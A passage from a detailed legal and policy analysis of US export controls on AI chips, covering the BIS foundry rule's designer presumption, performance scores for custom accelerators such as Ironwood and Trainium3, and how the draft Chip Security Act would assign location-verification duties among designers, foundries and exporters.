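If a designer's time runs out before BIS decides, TSMC can still make its chips if they are small enough to qualify by transistor count or if TSMC obtains an export license. A refusal doesn't create new license requirements. But the designer's attestation would no longer rebut the presumption, which could delay a company with many customers.

The list may also have grown. BIS can add companies at any time, and in April 2026 it estimated that the extension would lead to about 20 more approved designers. Alchip and GUC are obvious candidates, since both have long worked with TSMC and regularly work on advanced chips. The committee could consider Alchip's past work for Phytium, because it reviews an applicant's relationships with foreign companies.

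In November 2026, BIS changed the presumption again with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which leaves fewer ways to rebut it for designers in places where advanced AI chips need a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm analysis, explains that the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is located. The main route these designers lose is apparently the one through an approved OSAT. The Korean trade journalist 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, described this route as a fast track that BIS had sharply cut back to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through shell companies in third countries.

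BIS did not identify Taiwan as a place with a high risk of diversion, and the change doesn't affect authorized designers, so Alchip and GUC should see little difference for now. In 2027, a Taiwanese partner that is neither approved nor authorized would have to check whether the tighter conditions apply to it.

### When a listed and an unlisted firm share a design

The January 2025 rule adds definitions of "front-end fabricator" and "OSAT" but not of "designer". The note that creates the presumption refers to "the designer" of a chip, as if every chip had only one. ArentFox Schiff, another law firm, paraphrases the test as "whichever entity designed" the chip, which doesn't resolve cases where two companies designed it.

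Another part of the rule suggests that BIS thought of the designer as the company that buys the chips from the foundry. The quarterly report must state how many chips the foundry sold to the designer. This fits Nvidia, which both designs and buys its chips. Under the same reading, the designer of Ironwood is probably Broadcom. The designer of Trainium3 would be Alchip for one version and Amazon for the other, even though Alchip has a similar role in designing both.

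But the same report has separate entries for the designer of each chip and the authorized designer that bought it. One entry would be redundant if the two were always the same company, so BIS may have expected that a company might sometimes buy chips that another had designed. Or the drafting may just have been careless.

The rules for applicants instead emphasize knowledge of the chip. BIS won't approve a company that has never designed, assembled, tested or packaged chips and has no credible plans to, because such a company can't vouch for the performance of chips it hasn't worked on. By this reasoning, Google and Broadcom could both vouch for Ironwood. Amazon could vouch for Trainium3 because it did the front-end design, and Alchip probably could too, because it had to make the layout run at the intended speed.

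Suppose Amazon commissions a modest networking chip from Alchip, whose authorized status has expired, and TSMC wants to export the chip without a license. If Amazon is the designer, its datasheet is enough, but if Alchip is the designer, the datasheet is not enough, even if it is accurate. If both are designers, it is unclear from the rule whether a signature from one approved or authorized designer is enough or whether every designer must be approved or authorized.

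Requiring every designer of a chip to qualify would be hard to apply. Suppliers of IP blocks might count as designers, and some of them, such as Synopsys, weren't on the first list. A foundry would need to investigate every contributor to a chip to learn whether it could use a datasheet. It is more sensible to accept an attestation from any approved or authorized firm that did a substantial part of the design and knows the chip's performance.

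The weakness of the lenient reading is that a Chinese company could hire a Taiwanese or American design partner, much as Phytium hired Alchip, and the partner could then present itself as the designer. If the partner is authorized, its attestation could rebut the presumption for the chip, even though the real customer could never be approved itself.

Other controls would limit the damage. The attestation has to show that the chip is below the performance limits, so an honest partner could not use it to clear a powerful AI chip. Chips for a company on the Entity List may still need a license, whoever designed them. The foundry's questionnaire also covers other parties to the transaction, though only for authorized designers. The remaining danger is that a partner misstates the chip's performance, knowingly or not. An established firm has a lot to lose by lying, including its place on the list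 of approved designers.

The approved list also raises a question about subsidiaries, because it names Alphabet but not Google, and Amazon.com but not Annapurna Labs. BIS surely meant to include Google, since listing only a holding company that designs no chips would make little sense. Still, the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to confirm that wholly owned subsidiaries, wherever they are located, share the status of their approved US parents. Its argument was mostly about packaging companies, but the request covered designers too.

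None of the association's seven comments on the foundry provisions asked who the designer is when several companies share the work. Its members may have thought the answer was obvious, or they may have preferred to leave the question open. The question also mattered less in 2025, when nearly every important partner was either on the list or able to use the authorized route, but it will matter more when that route narrows. Companies can ask BIS in comments on the November 2026 rule, which it is accepting until January 19, 2027.

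### What designer status does for an Ironwood

For the most powerful chips, the designer's attestation makes no difference. The export classification uses a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can do per second at its theoretical peak, in trillions. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Chipmakers usually count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

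Google gives Ironwood's peak speed as 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure already counts each step as two operations, so it equals 2 × MacTOPS, and MacTOPS is 2,307. The score is therefore:

TPP = 2 × 2,307 × 8 = 4,614 × 8 = 36,912

A data center chip falls under 3A090.a if its score is 4,800 or more. Ironwood scores 7.7 times that. Its performance density doesn't matter, because BIS considers density only for chips that score below 4,800. To get under the threshold at 8 bits, a chip has to do fewer than 600 trillion operations per second, about 13% of Ironwood's speed. The classification also mentions tensor processing units, so Google couldn't argue that it applies only to GPUs.

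An honest attestation from Google or Broadcom would thus confirm that Ironwood is a controlled chip. Both companies are on the approved list, but that can't change the chip's classification. For a chip this powerful, the designer's status matters only for license exceptions, which allow certain shipments of a controlled chip without a license.

Under the January 2025 rule, two exceptions apply to a 3A090.a chip only if an approved or authorized designer designed it. The first, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), covered shipments to companies in a set of favored countries. The second, Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM), covers shipments for developing, producing or storing chips.

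Both exceptions came from the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration published one day before the foundry rule, as Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule but left its text in the regulations. The foundry rule stayed in force throughout, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

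BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, license exception ACM survives, but a number of other exceptions are gone. AIA is almost certainly one of those removed, since it depended on the withdrawn rule's division of countries and has little use without a worldwide license requirement. ACM's condition about approved and authorized designers should still apply, because it came from the foundry rule.

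The withdrawal also reduced the number of shipments that need an exception. An Ironwood shipped from Taiwan to a Google data center in the United States is no longer subject to the worldwide requirement. BIS now requires licenses for a narrower set of destinations, including China and other countries of concern. In the same rule, it added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion.

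Malaysia matters because Broadcom has a warehouse there. Broadcom probably has two ways to avoid needing a license for Ironwoods stored in that warehouse. First, the new requirement for the five countries excludes companies headquartered in the US, subject to reporting. Second, ACM also covers storage, and Ironwood qualifies because both of its likely designers are on the approved list.

A Taiwanese partner has fewer options. If Alchip wanted to store Trainium3 chips in Malaysia on its own account, it probably could not use the exclusion for US companies. Trainium3 is presumably also above the performance threshold, so Alchip would need ACM or a license. Until the end of 2026, ACM should be available whichever company counts as the designer, since Amazon is approved and Alchip can be authorized. If Alchip's status then lapsed, whether it needed a license would depend on whether BIS treated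 Amazon as the designer. This is one of the few situations in which the missing definition could decide whether custom accelerators need a license.

The other main part of the November rule may affect custom accelerators more, because their owners often rent them out instead of selling them. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. The new rule requires a license to ship advanced chips if the company shipping them knows they will go to a data center that gives companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. At 36,912 TPP each, 326 Ironwood chips exceed that threshold.

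This requirement applies to the company that exports or transfers the chips, regardless of who designed them. If a foreign data center later starts selling that much computing power to such customers, its owner or operator may need a license. Google could therefore be responsible for TPUs in its own foreign data centers. For racks that Broadcom sells, responsibility could move from Broadcom to the buyer or the company running the building.

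## Whom the Chip Security Act would bind

Under the foundry rule, a chip designer only has to give reliable information about its chips. The Chip Security Act would require a security mechanism, such as location verification, for covered chips that go abroad. At least five versions of the bill have circulated since May 2025. The main requirement in each applies to the chip and doesn't specify which company has to supply the mechanism.

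### How the text changed

Senator Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the Senate on May 8, 2025, and Representative Huizenga of Michigan introduced a nearly identical bill in the House. Each gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require covered chips "to be outfitted with" location verification before they went abroad. That phrase doesn't specify who must do the outfitting, so Google, Broadcom and a server reseller could each have read the bill and concluded that another company was responsible.

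The Chip Security Act clearly assigned only the duty to report. Anyone with a license or other authorization to export a covered chip would have to tell BIS promptly about credible information that the chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. This duty would cover only shipments that need permission. Since BIS withdrew the worldwide licensing system in November 2026, a TPU bound for a Google data center in Western Europe probably needs no license, in which case no one would have to report.

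An edited July 2025 draft, also titled the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced most of the provisions that matter to chipmakers. Huizenga's amendment to the annual defense bill, dated June 28, 2026, kept them but changed several.

| | May 2025 bills | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for Commerce to impose the requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
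| What a covered chip needs | Location verification | Security that implements location verification | Security that can show whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern |
| Who reports a suspected diversion | License holders | License holders | Left to Commerce |
| Who supplies information for Commerce's record of chips | License holders | License holders | Anyone involved in design, manufacture, sale, export or several other tasks |
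| Foundries that don't design the chip | No exemption | Exempt from every requirement | Exempt from the security mechanism requirements |
| Attestation by a US company | Not mentioned | Allowed | Allowed, with more conditions and more possible signers |

Some smaller edits matter as much as the new provisions. For example, a July 2025 edit changed "outfitted with" to "secured by". A chip in a locked, well-run building can be secure even if nobody has added anything to it.

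The July draft was also meant for products "marketed" for AI data centers, so Google could have argued that a TPU it kept for itself wasn't marketed to anyone. The June 2026 amendment closes this gap by covering products "designed or marketed" for data centers. It excludes network switch chips and ordinary CPUs, but a custom accelerator is surely close enough to a GPU to count as a "similar" product.

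Between these two texts, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its own version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main requirement, which had changed from verifying a chip's location to determining whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern. This is easier to do, because a chip that responds to a landmark in Dublin within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away and can't be in China, even if its city is unknown. The drafts before and after the committee's version both contain the fabricator exemption, so that version probably did too.

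The committee wanted reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment replaced that phrase with a requirement that goes only as far as Commerce's recommendations to Congress. Commerce would therefore have a great deal of control over how strict the law is.

### What Congress has done so far

The chip provisions are now part of the negotiations over the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's was still a committee text, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). It is uncertain whether the House's bill includes Huizenga's amendment.

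The effort to add the Chip Security Act and two other export control measures to the defense bill was under way by July, when *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections. The Senate Banking Committee handles export controls, so its chair, Tim Scott, had a large say. On December 3, Scott signaled support for the measures for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026), which quotes Politico.

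Faisal (2026) reported the next day, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, that Scott's approval was the last the measures needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. The negotiators had not yet released a final text, though Bloomberg expected one within days. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the negotiators kept a way to comply without putting anything in the chip. The June amendment is a good guide to the rest, but the final wording could differ on any point, including the exemption for fabricators.

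### Who would have to comply

The June amendment would have Commerce require a security mechanism for any covered product that someone exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. (A reexport is a shipment of a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another.) When writing the rule, Commerce would have to ask the public how to clarify "the categories of persons subject to this requirement". Congress would thus let Commerce decide who must comply. The mechanisms could also vary "by party", so Commerce could treat a large cloud company and a small reseller differently.

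Commerce would have 210 days after the law takes effect to tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose, 270 days to propose a rule and one year to finish it. If the president signed the bill on December 20, 2026, Commerce's report would be due on July 18, 2027 and its proposed rule on September 16. Investors expect the production tape-out of Google's ninth-generation TPU in the second quarter of 2027. If the signing and the tape-out both happen on schedule, Google and MediaTek could finish the chip's circuits before they know which mechanisms Commerce wants or which company has to provide one.

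The exporter is the most natural company to bind. The requirement begins when a chip moves, and Huizenga's amendment treats any breach as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US export control law. BIS has held exporters responsible for their shipments for years.

But the exporter may not be able to comply alone. If Broadcom sold Ironwood racks to a customer abroad, Broadcom would probably be the exporter, but Google probably holds the firmware signing key. So Broadcom would need Google's help to make the chips respond to a landmark server. Commerce might therefore prefer to bind the designer, or both companies, and the amendment seems to allow either.

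The fabricator exemption is the main sign, though a weak one, that Congress was thinking about chipmakers as well as exporters. A foundry can also be an exporter. TSMC, for example, reexports finished chips when it sends them from Taiwan to a packaging company in Malaysia, so the exemption is useful even if the rule binds only exporters. The amendment is not quite a designer-based mandate, because it exempts some companies that don't design the chip but doesn't explicitly require designers to supply the mechanism.

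Commerce's power to demand information is much broader. The amendment lets it keep a record of each covered product's location and current user. Commerce can require information for that record from "any person involved in the design, manufacture, sale, physical security" or distribution of an exported product, or in certain other tasks. For a TPU, this would include Google, Broadcom or MediaTek, TSMC, and a company such as Fluidstack that runs the machines. The 2025 texts placed this requirement only on license holders.

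This power would help with the location register, since no single company has all the data for a custom accelerator. Commerce could ask Broadcom for delivery records and Google for the public keys that identify its chips. Commerce would find it harder to justify demanding RTL code or secret keys, because the information must be "needed to maintain the record".

### The exemption for fabricators

The exemption is in a list of "rules of construction", which explain how to read the rest of the law. Under one of these rules, nothing in the section directs Commerce to apply the mechanism requirements to a person that fabricates covered products, "unless the person also designs the respective" products.

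A law that doesn't direct an agency to do something may still permit it. Another item on the list preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers, and Commerce has already used its general export powers to impose the January 2025 due diligence rule on foundries. TSMC would have a strong argument that Congress meant to leave it out of the mechanism requirements, but it wouldn't be completely immune. It would also have to answer Commerce's requests for information, which the exemption doesn't cover.

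The amendment defines terms such as "export" and "Secretary", but not "designs" or "fabricates". The information power covers anyone "involved in the design" of a product, while a foundry loses its exemption only if it "designs" the product. If Congress meant these phrases to differ, a company can be involved in a chip's design without being a designer. Synopsys, which licenses the SerDes for Trainium3, would be an example.

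This reading, like any sensible one, also exempts TSMC for Trainium3 and Ironwood, because TSMC makes those chips but doesn't design them. TSMC does supply packaging technology for Trainium3, and foundries add dummy transistors to the chips they make. But if small contributions like these counted as design, hardly any foundry could use the exemption, and it would have little purpose.

GUC doesn't fabricate chips, so the exemption doesn't apply to it. It might have to comply if Commerce chose to bind design partners, or if Commerce chose to bind exporters and GUC shipped the chips. TSMC's stake in GUC doesn't change that.

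TSMC should keep its exemption even if GUC does the back-end design of an accelerator that TSMC makes. Commerce could argue that TSMC "also designs" the chip because of its influence over GUC. But the exemption is about "the person" that fabricates, and GUC and TSMC are separate legal persons. The drafters explicitly included a company's subsidiaries in the provision on attestation, but not in the exemption. GUC probably isn't TSMC's subsidiary in the ordinary sense either, because TSMC holds a minority of the shares.

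Samsung and Intel both design their own chips and make chips for other companies. Because of the word "respective", the exemption applies product by product. Intel would not be exempt for a covered accelerator that it designs and makes in its own factory, but it would be exempt for one that it makes from another company's finished layout. Similarly, Samsung could design a phone processor and still be exempt for an AI chip that another company designed.

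The exemption is less clear when a foundry does part of the design for a customer. Suppose Samsung turned a customer's RTL code into a layout and then made the chip. If that back-end work counts as design, Samsung would lose its exemption. If GUC did the same layout work and TSMC made the chip, TSMC would keep its exemption because the layout engineers work for another company. A foundry could therefore keep its exemption by moving its design team into a separate company, and the amendment has no rule against this.

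Intel is expected to package a future TPU whose silicon comes from TSMC. The January 2025 rule distinguishes front-end fabricators from OSATs, but the amendment uses neither term. If "fabricates" means only making the silicon, Intel has no exemption for that TPU. That would matter only if Commerce decided to bind packagers, which seems unlikely because Intel would control neither the chip's logic nor its firmware.

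A covered product can also be a whole computer. A contractor that builds TPU racks from another company's plans could therefore claim that it fabricates a covered product without designing it. Chip engineers rarely use "fabricate" this way, but the wording allows it.

### Exports and hardware changes

The amendment does not direct Commerce to apply the rules to covered products inside the United States, so a company that used its accelerators only there could ignore the requirement. For example, if Google brings a TPU from Taiwan straight to a data center in Iowa and leaves it there, neither Google nor its partner has to provide a mechanism.

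The route a chip takes can change this. Moving an Ironwood from Taiwan to Broadcom's warehouse in Malaysia would be a reexport, so the chip would need a mechanism even if its final destination was in the United States. Since a landmark can't check a boxed chip, Broadcom would need some form of inventory check, or it could ship the chips directly to their destination.

The requirement would also have little effect on accelerators already abroad when the rule begins, though it would apply if they later moved to another country or to a new user in the same country. It could also apply to older chips exported from the United States. If Amazon retired a Trainium server in Virginia and sold it to a buyer in Brazil, the server would need a mechanism when it left. Alchip or Marvell might have finished its design work years earlier, so Amazon would have to add the mechanism, probably through firmware.

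The amendment doesn't direct Commerce to require location verification that needs "physical changes to hardware". The U.S. House of Representatives draft of July 2025 excluded any "hardware-based" location verification, which might have ruled out a check that relied on a secret key already in the chip. The newer wording is better in this respect because Commerce can ask a company to use a key and root of trust that the chip already has. Commerce would still have trouble using this law to demand that the company add them.

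For custom accelerators, this shifts the work from the design partner toward whoever signs the firmware. If a chip lacks the right circuits, Commerce would have to accept another mechanism. The limit seems to apply even to chips that haven't taped out. Arguing that adding a circuit to such a chip isn't a "change", because the hardware doesn't exist yet, seems strained and would make the limit nearly worthless for new chips.

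But the limit applies only to location verification. Within two years of enactment, Commerce must also study possible improvements, including ways to prevent tampering. It may then make them mandatory within two years of completing the study. If the bill passes in December 2026, a requirement based on the first study could arrive as late as the end of 2030. Some kinds of tamper protection need new circuits or a new package, so requiring them would give a design partner much more to do.

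The Chip Security Act also would not direct Commerce to require anything that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing. The May 2025 bills would have required Commerce to study workload verification and ways to alter smuggled chips. The June amendment omits both topics, although Commerce could still study other methods it considers appropriate.

### Why attestation suits cloud companies

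The amendment allows several kinds of mechanism: on-site audits or inventories, periodic attestations, location checks through a landmark server, and other methods that Commerce finds reliable. Only the landmark check requires the chip itself to do anything. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the measures, said that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged", according to Faisal, but under the June text many chips could leave without a tag.

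In an attestation, a company confirms that all its covered products are accounted for. This is different from the cryptographic attestation that a chip signs with its secret key. The company can be headquartered in the US, a subsidiary of such a company, or another entity that Commerce considers reliable. Commerce must also find that the US company or its subsidiaries keep continuous and secure control of the products and handle their operation, repair and disposal.

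Google could easily meet these conditions for TPUs in its own data centers abroad. Its staff install the chips, its servers run them, and it never needs to sell them. Google could count the chips, check the count against its records and sign a statement. Broadcom and MediaTek would have nothing to do, whichever company had designed the chip. Amazon is in a similar position with Trainium, because customers rent the chips through its cloud and its Annapurna unit already monitors them continuously. Meta could do the same for any MTIA chips it placed in its own foreign data centers.

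With attestation, a cloud company also doesn't have to write and test new firmware, open its firewall to outside servers or give a regulator a way to contact its accelerators. A small reseller would find it much harder to qualify, because it loses control of the chips when it sells them.

Sales of custom accelerators make attestation harder. If Anthropic bought Ironwood racks from Broadcom and hired a contractor to run them in another country, Broadcom would no longer control the chips, and Anthropic, though a US company, might not be operating them. The amendment allows others to repair the chips under the US company's direct supervision, but it has no similar allowance for operating them. Commerce could decide that Anthropic still operates the chips through its contractor, but it could also insist on audits or landmark checks.

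Outside financing is less of an obstacle. The amendment's test is who controls and operates the chips, so an investment fund could hold title to them while a cloud company runs them. The provision for other reliable entities is more confusing, because Commerce can accept an attestation from a foreign company, but the condition about continuous control mentions only US companies and their subsidiaries. A foreign data center operator might face a looser standard than Google, or it might need an American company to vouch for it, though the drafters probably intended neither result.

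Rehman points out that Commerce decides which mechanism is required, so a cloud company can't just choose attestation. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, which would give a dishonest operator time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. Periodic attestation has a similar weakness, since the company reports on itself. But a large American cloud company would risk heavy penalties by lying, and the known smuggling cases involve GPUs that passed through resellers and front companies. I would worry more about an attestation from an unfamiliar foreign operator than about one from Google.

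Attestation does not address remote use, because Google could truthfully confirm that every TPU was in its Singapore data center while a Chinese company rented time on them. Under the June amendment, Commerce would study mechanisms that reveal whether someone has illegally "accessed" a chip, but the requirement covers only diversion. The BIS rule of November 2026 deals with remote access separately.

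### Whether the requirement is feasible

When lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, they said the technology already existed. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

Nvidia belongs to the association, but its engineers may see the matter differently. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, recalled that Nvidia representatives' reaction in private was "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account is not strong evidence by itself.

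Nvidia's public actions make the account more believable. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor chips across data centers and can indicate which country the chips are in. According to Faisal, Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026 that it would require the software for its "neocloud" customers (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The US government could use the software's tracking for audits. Three days later, at a Senate hearing, Jensen Huang acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, which he had earlier denied.

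None of this proves that the software could defeat a determined smuggler, and Nvidia wouldn't tell Reuters whether it could prevent smuggling. The association is right that nobody has tested location verification across the whole industry, though calling it "untested" leaves out the demonstration on Nvidia's H100. The word "infeasible" is harder to defend, because the June text limits the first requirement to techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect, and audits and inventories certainly are feasible.

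The association's objection is stronger for custom accelerators. Foster's account covers only Nvidia, and it isn't publicly established that every accelerator from Google, Amazon and Meta has its own secret key. A chip without one could still comply through an audit or attestation, but a landmark couldn't reliably identify it.

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, with a license check before the chip could connect. That would go well beyond the June amendment, which avoids mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions. If Congress extended the license requirement to custom accelerators, a cloud company could no longer comply just by stating that it knew where its chips were. Someone would have to build the license check into each accelerator or the system around it.

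## Rival tests of who the designer is

Neither the foundry rule nor the Chip Security Act defines "designer", so the Commerce Department or a court would have to settle on a meaning. At least five are plausible. The designer of a chip could be whichever firm:

1. sets the specification, meaning that it decides what the chip must do and can accept or reject the result (the specification test);
2. writes the RTL code (the code test);
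3. produces the final layout that goes to the foundry (the layout test);
4. orders the chips from the foundry and owns them when they are finished (the order test); or
5. controls the chip's identity keys and the key that approves its firmware (the key test).

All five tests give the same answer for an Nvidia GPU, which may be why lawmakers haven't chosen among them, but the answers often differ for custom accelerators. The arguments for and against the tests, and the results of applying them, are the writer's analysis unless a source is named.

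### Tests based on the design work

The specification test rests on the premise that a governance feature is a requirement like any other. A chip must run at a certain speed, stay within a power budget and, if a regulator insists, sign a number sent by a landmark. A second premise is that the firm that writes the requirements can add one more before circuit design begins, when it costs least, and its contractors then have to deliver it. If the duty should fall on a firm that can make the others comply, it should fall on the firm that writes the requirements. With Trainium3, for example, Alchip couldn't add a root of trust on its own initiative and expect Amazon to accept the chip.

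Setting requirements probably doesn't amount to designing, though. Someone who asks an architect for three bedrooms and a sunny kitchen hasn't designed the house. A start-up could send a partner ten pages of performance targets and leave thousands of decisions to the partner's engineers. Large customers tell Nvidia what they want from its next GPU, but people don't generally call them its designers.

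The right to accept or reject the result helps with the Nvidia example, because an unhappy customer can decline to buy a GPU but can't stop Nvidia from producing it. A drafter could make the test more precise by also asking who can block sales of the chip to anyone else. The start-up would still count as the designer of a chip it barely understands, but it could at least write the governance feature into its ten pages.

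The code test is closer to what engineers mean by design. Any governance feature that needs new digital circuits has to appear in the RTL code, so the firm that writes the code can add the feature and tell whether it works. Companies guard source code carefully, so they probably also have a record of who wrote what. The test works best when one team writes nearly all the logic, as Amazon's Annapurna unit seems to have done for Trainium3.

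Many chips have no single author. Suppose the commissioning firm writes 60% of the code, the design partner 25% and vendors of IP blocks the other 15%. If the designer is whoever wrote most of the code, the commissioning firm has the duty, but the root of trust may be in the vendors' 15%. If every author is a designer, a chip could have a dozen designers. Lines of code are also a poor measure of the work in the SerDes, which is partly analog.

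A regulator would also have trouble checking authorship. In the foundry rule, BIS preferred measures that companies can confirm without judging the design, such as manufacturing process and transistor count. To find out who wrote a block of RTL code, BIS would need access to files that the companies keep secret even from some of their own staff.

The layout test avoids much of this difficulty. Each die has one final layout, and a foundry that keeps to its contract won't make a circuit that isn't in that layout. The firm that produces the layout is therefore the last one that could notice a missing circuit and refuse to continue. The foundry has the file and knows who sent it and when, so a regulator could usually identify the designer within a day. The test works best when the firm that produces the layout also helps develop the logic, as Broadcom does for Ironwood.

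This test rests on the weak premise that the firm that produces the layout can decide what the chip does. Alchip might see that Amazon's netlist contains no root of trust, but it would have to rewrite Amazon's logic to add one, and Amazon would find the change when it compared the netlist with its own code. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment would make this problem worse because it would leave most of the early work to firmware, which the layout firm usually can't sign.

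The test has to depend on who produced the layout, not on who sends it to the foundry. Otherwise, a partner could email the file to its customer, let the customer forward it to TSMC, and no longer count as the designer.

### Tests based on control of the finished chip

Export controls are mostly about shipments, and a chip's owner normally decides where it goes and knows who is buying it. If governance features are meant to catch diversion, the duty arguably belongs with the firm that could divert the chip or sell it to someone who will. Purchase orders and invoices would settle most disputes about which firm that is. The foundry rule gives this order test some support, because the quarterly report includes the number of chips the foundry sold to the designer. The racks that Broadcom sells to Anthropic are the most favorable example, since Broadcom has the delivery records and deals with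 the customer.

But buying a chip from a foundry is not evidence of having designed it. Alchip did a similar amount of design work on both versions of Trainium3, yet under the order test it is the designer of one version, Anita, while Amazon is the designer of the other, Mariana. If the two companies agreed to change who pays TSMC, the designer under this test would change even if the chip's design stayed the same.

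The order test also makes "designer" mean nearly the same thing as "exporter", a role that export law already covers. And the result depends on when one checks. Broadcom owns an Ironwood when it leaves the factory, but a month later the owner may be Google, Anthropic or an investment fund.

The signing-key test treats whoever controls the firmware signing key as the designer, because that firm decides whether the chip ever responds to a landmark. If a duty should fall only on a firm that can carry it out, this is the right firm for any feature that needs only firmware. The argument is strongest for chips already in service, because no other firm can add the feature to them.

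This test assumes a single key holder, but there is often more than one. OpenTitan's scheme divides firmware signing between two parties, and a third could control the identity keys. A drafter would have to pick one key, and the most sensible choice would be the key that signs the firmware producing the signed reply.

A worse problem is that a chip that accepts unsigned firmware has no signing key, so under this test it might have no designer and no one would have to provide the feature. Companies would then have a reason to make their chips less secure. The test also departs from the ordinary meaning of "design". A court would probably be reluctant to accept that a company designs a chip by approving updates for it, particularly if the company bought the chip finished.

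### Results in five hard cases

Four of the cases are American programs: Ironwood, on which Broadcom was Google's only design partner; the TPU 8t, with a compute die from Google and an I/O die from MediaTek; Trainium3, which Alchip laid out; and the Ironwood racks that Broadcom sells to Anthropic. The fifth is a custom chip that a Chinese company orders from an American partner, and there is less evidence for it.

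*China's ByteDance collaborates with Broadcom to develop advanced AI chip* (Reuters, 2024) cited two sources who said that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, was working with Broadcom on a 5-nanometer AI chip that TSMC would make and that would comply with US export restrictions. Fortune (2024) cited an unnamed source who said that the companies had discussed such a chip but had not reached a deal, and that Broadcom already supplied an older 7-nanometer AI processor for ByteDance's data centers. Broadcom's own press releases name ByteDance as a customer, which supports the business relationship but not the 5-nanometer project. Neither report explains how the companies would have divided the design work.

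The table shows the designer under each test.

| Chip | Specification | Code | Layout | Order | Key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood, for Google | Google | Google, probably with Broadcom | Broadcom | Broadcom | Probably Google |
| TPU 8t | Google | Probably Google for the compute die and MediaTek for the I/O die | Probably MediaTek for the I/O die; unknown for the compute die | Unknown | Probably Google |
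| Trainium3 | Amazon | Amazon | Alchip | Amazon for most chips, Alchip for the rest | Probably Amazon |
| Ironwood racks sold to Anthropic | Google | Google, probably with Broadcom | Broadcom | Broadcom | Probably Google |
| Reported ByteDance chip | ByteDance | Unknown | Probably Broadcom | Probably Broadcom | Unknown |

The key column is the least certain. For the TPUs, it relies on Google's practice with its Titan security chips, and for Trainium3 it relies on Amazon's close control of its own servers.

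Whether Google or Broadcom has the duty for Ironwood depends on which test is used. Both are American companies that BIS has approved as designers, so the government could enforce the duty against either one. But now that the chip is finished, probably only Google can still add a feature.

Under the code test, the TPU 8t has two designers, neither of which designed the whole product. One could refine the test by choosing the designer of whichever die makes the package powerful enough to regulate, which for the 8t would be Google. This may not work for the ninth-generation TPU, which reportedly has a Core A, presumably from Google, and a Core B from MediaTek. If two such cores each did half of an Ironwood's computing, each would have a total processing performance of 36,912 ÷ 2 = 18,456. That is nearly four times the export threshold of 4,800, so both companies would again count as designers.

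Trainium3 is the easiest of the five cases. Amazon does so much of the work itself that, for most of the chips, only the layout test gives a different answer, Alchip. That answer is the least useful one because Alchip probably can't add a feature without Amazon's consent.

When Broadcom sells an Ironwood to Anthropic, the results of the specification, code and layout tests rightly stay the same, since nobody has redesigned the chip. Google would then have a duty for chips that it didn't sell and doesn't operate. This is less unfair than it sounds if Google still signs the firmware. If Google instead let Anthropic install its own signing key, Anthropic would become the designer under the key test, even though it had no part in making the chip.

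In the American programs, the specification test has the advantage of identifying a large US company with strong reasons to stay on good terms with Commerce. In the ByteDance case, it identifies a Chinese company with little reason to help Washington locate its chips. The layout and order tests have the advantage there because they identify Broadcom, which would risk its place on the approved list if it ignored the rules.

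A governance mandate might not apply to the ByteDance chip. If "compliant" meant that the chip was below the performance thresholds, it wasn't a covered chip. If it was above them, Broadcom would have needed a license to send it to China, and BIS could have refused to grant one. The designer's identity matters more for covered chips that a Chinese company wants to use in other countries, and for the presumption that a foundry must rebut before it ships a weaker chip.

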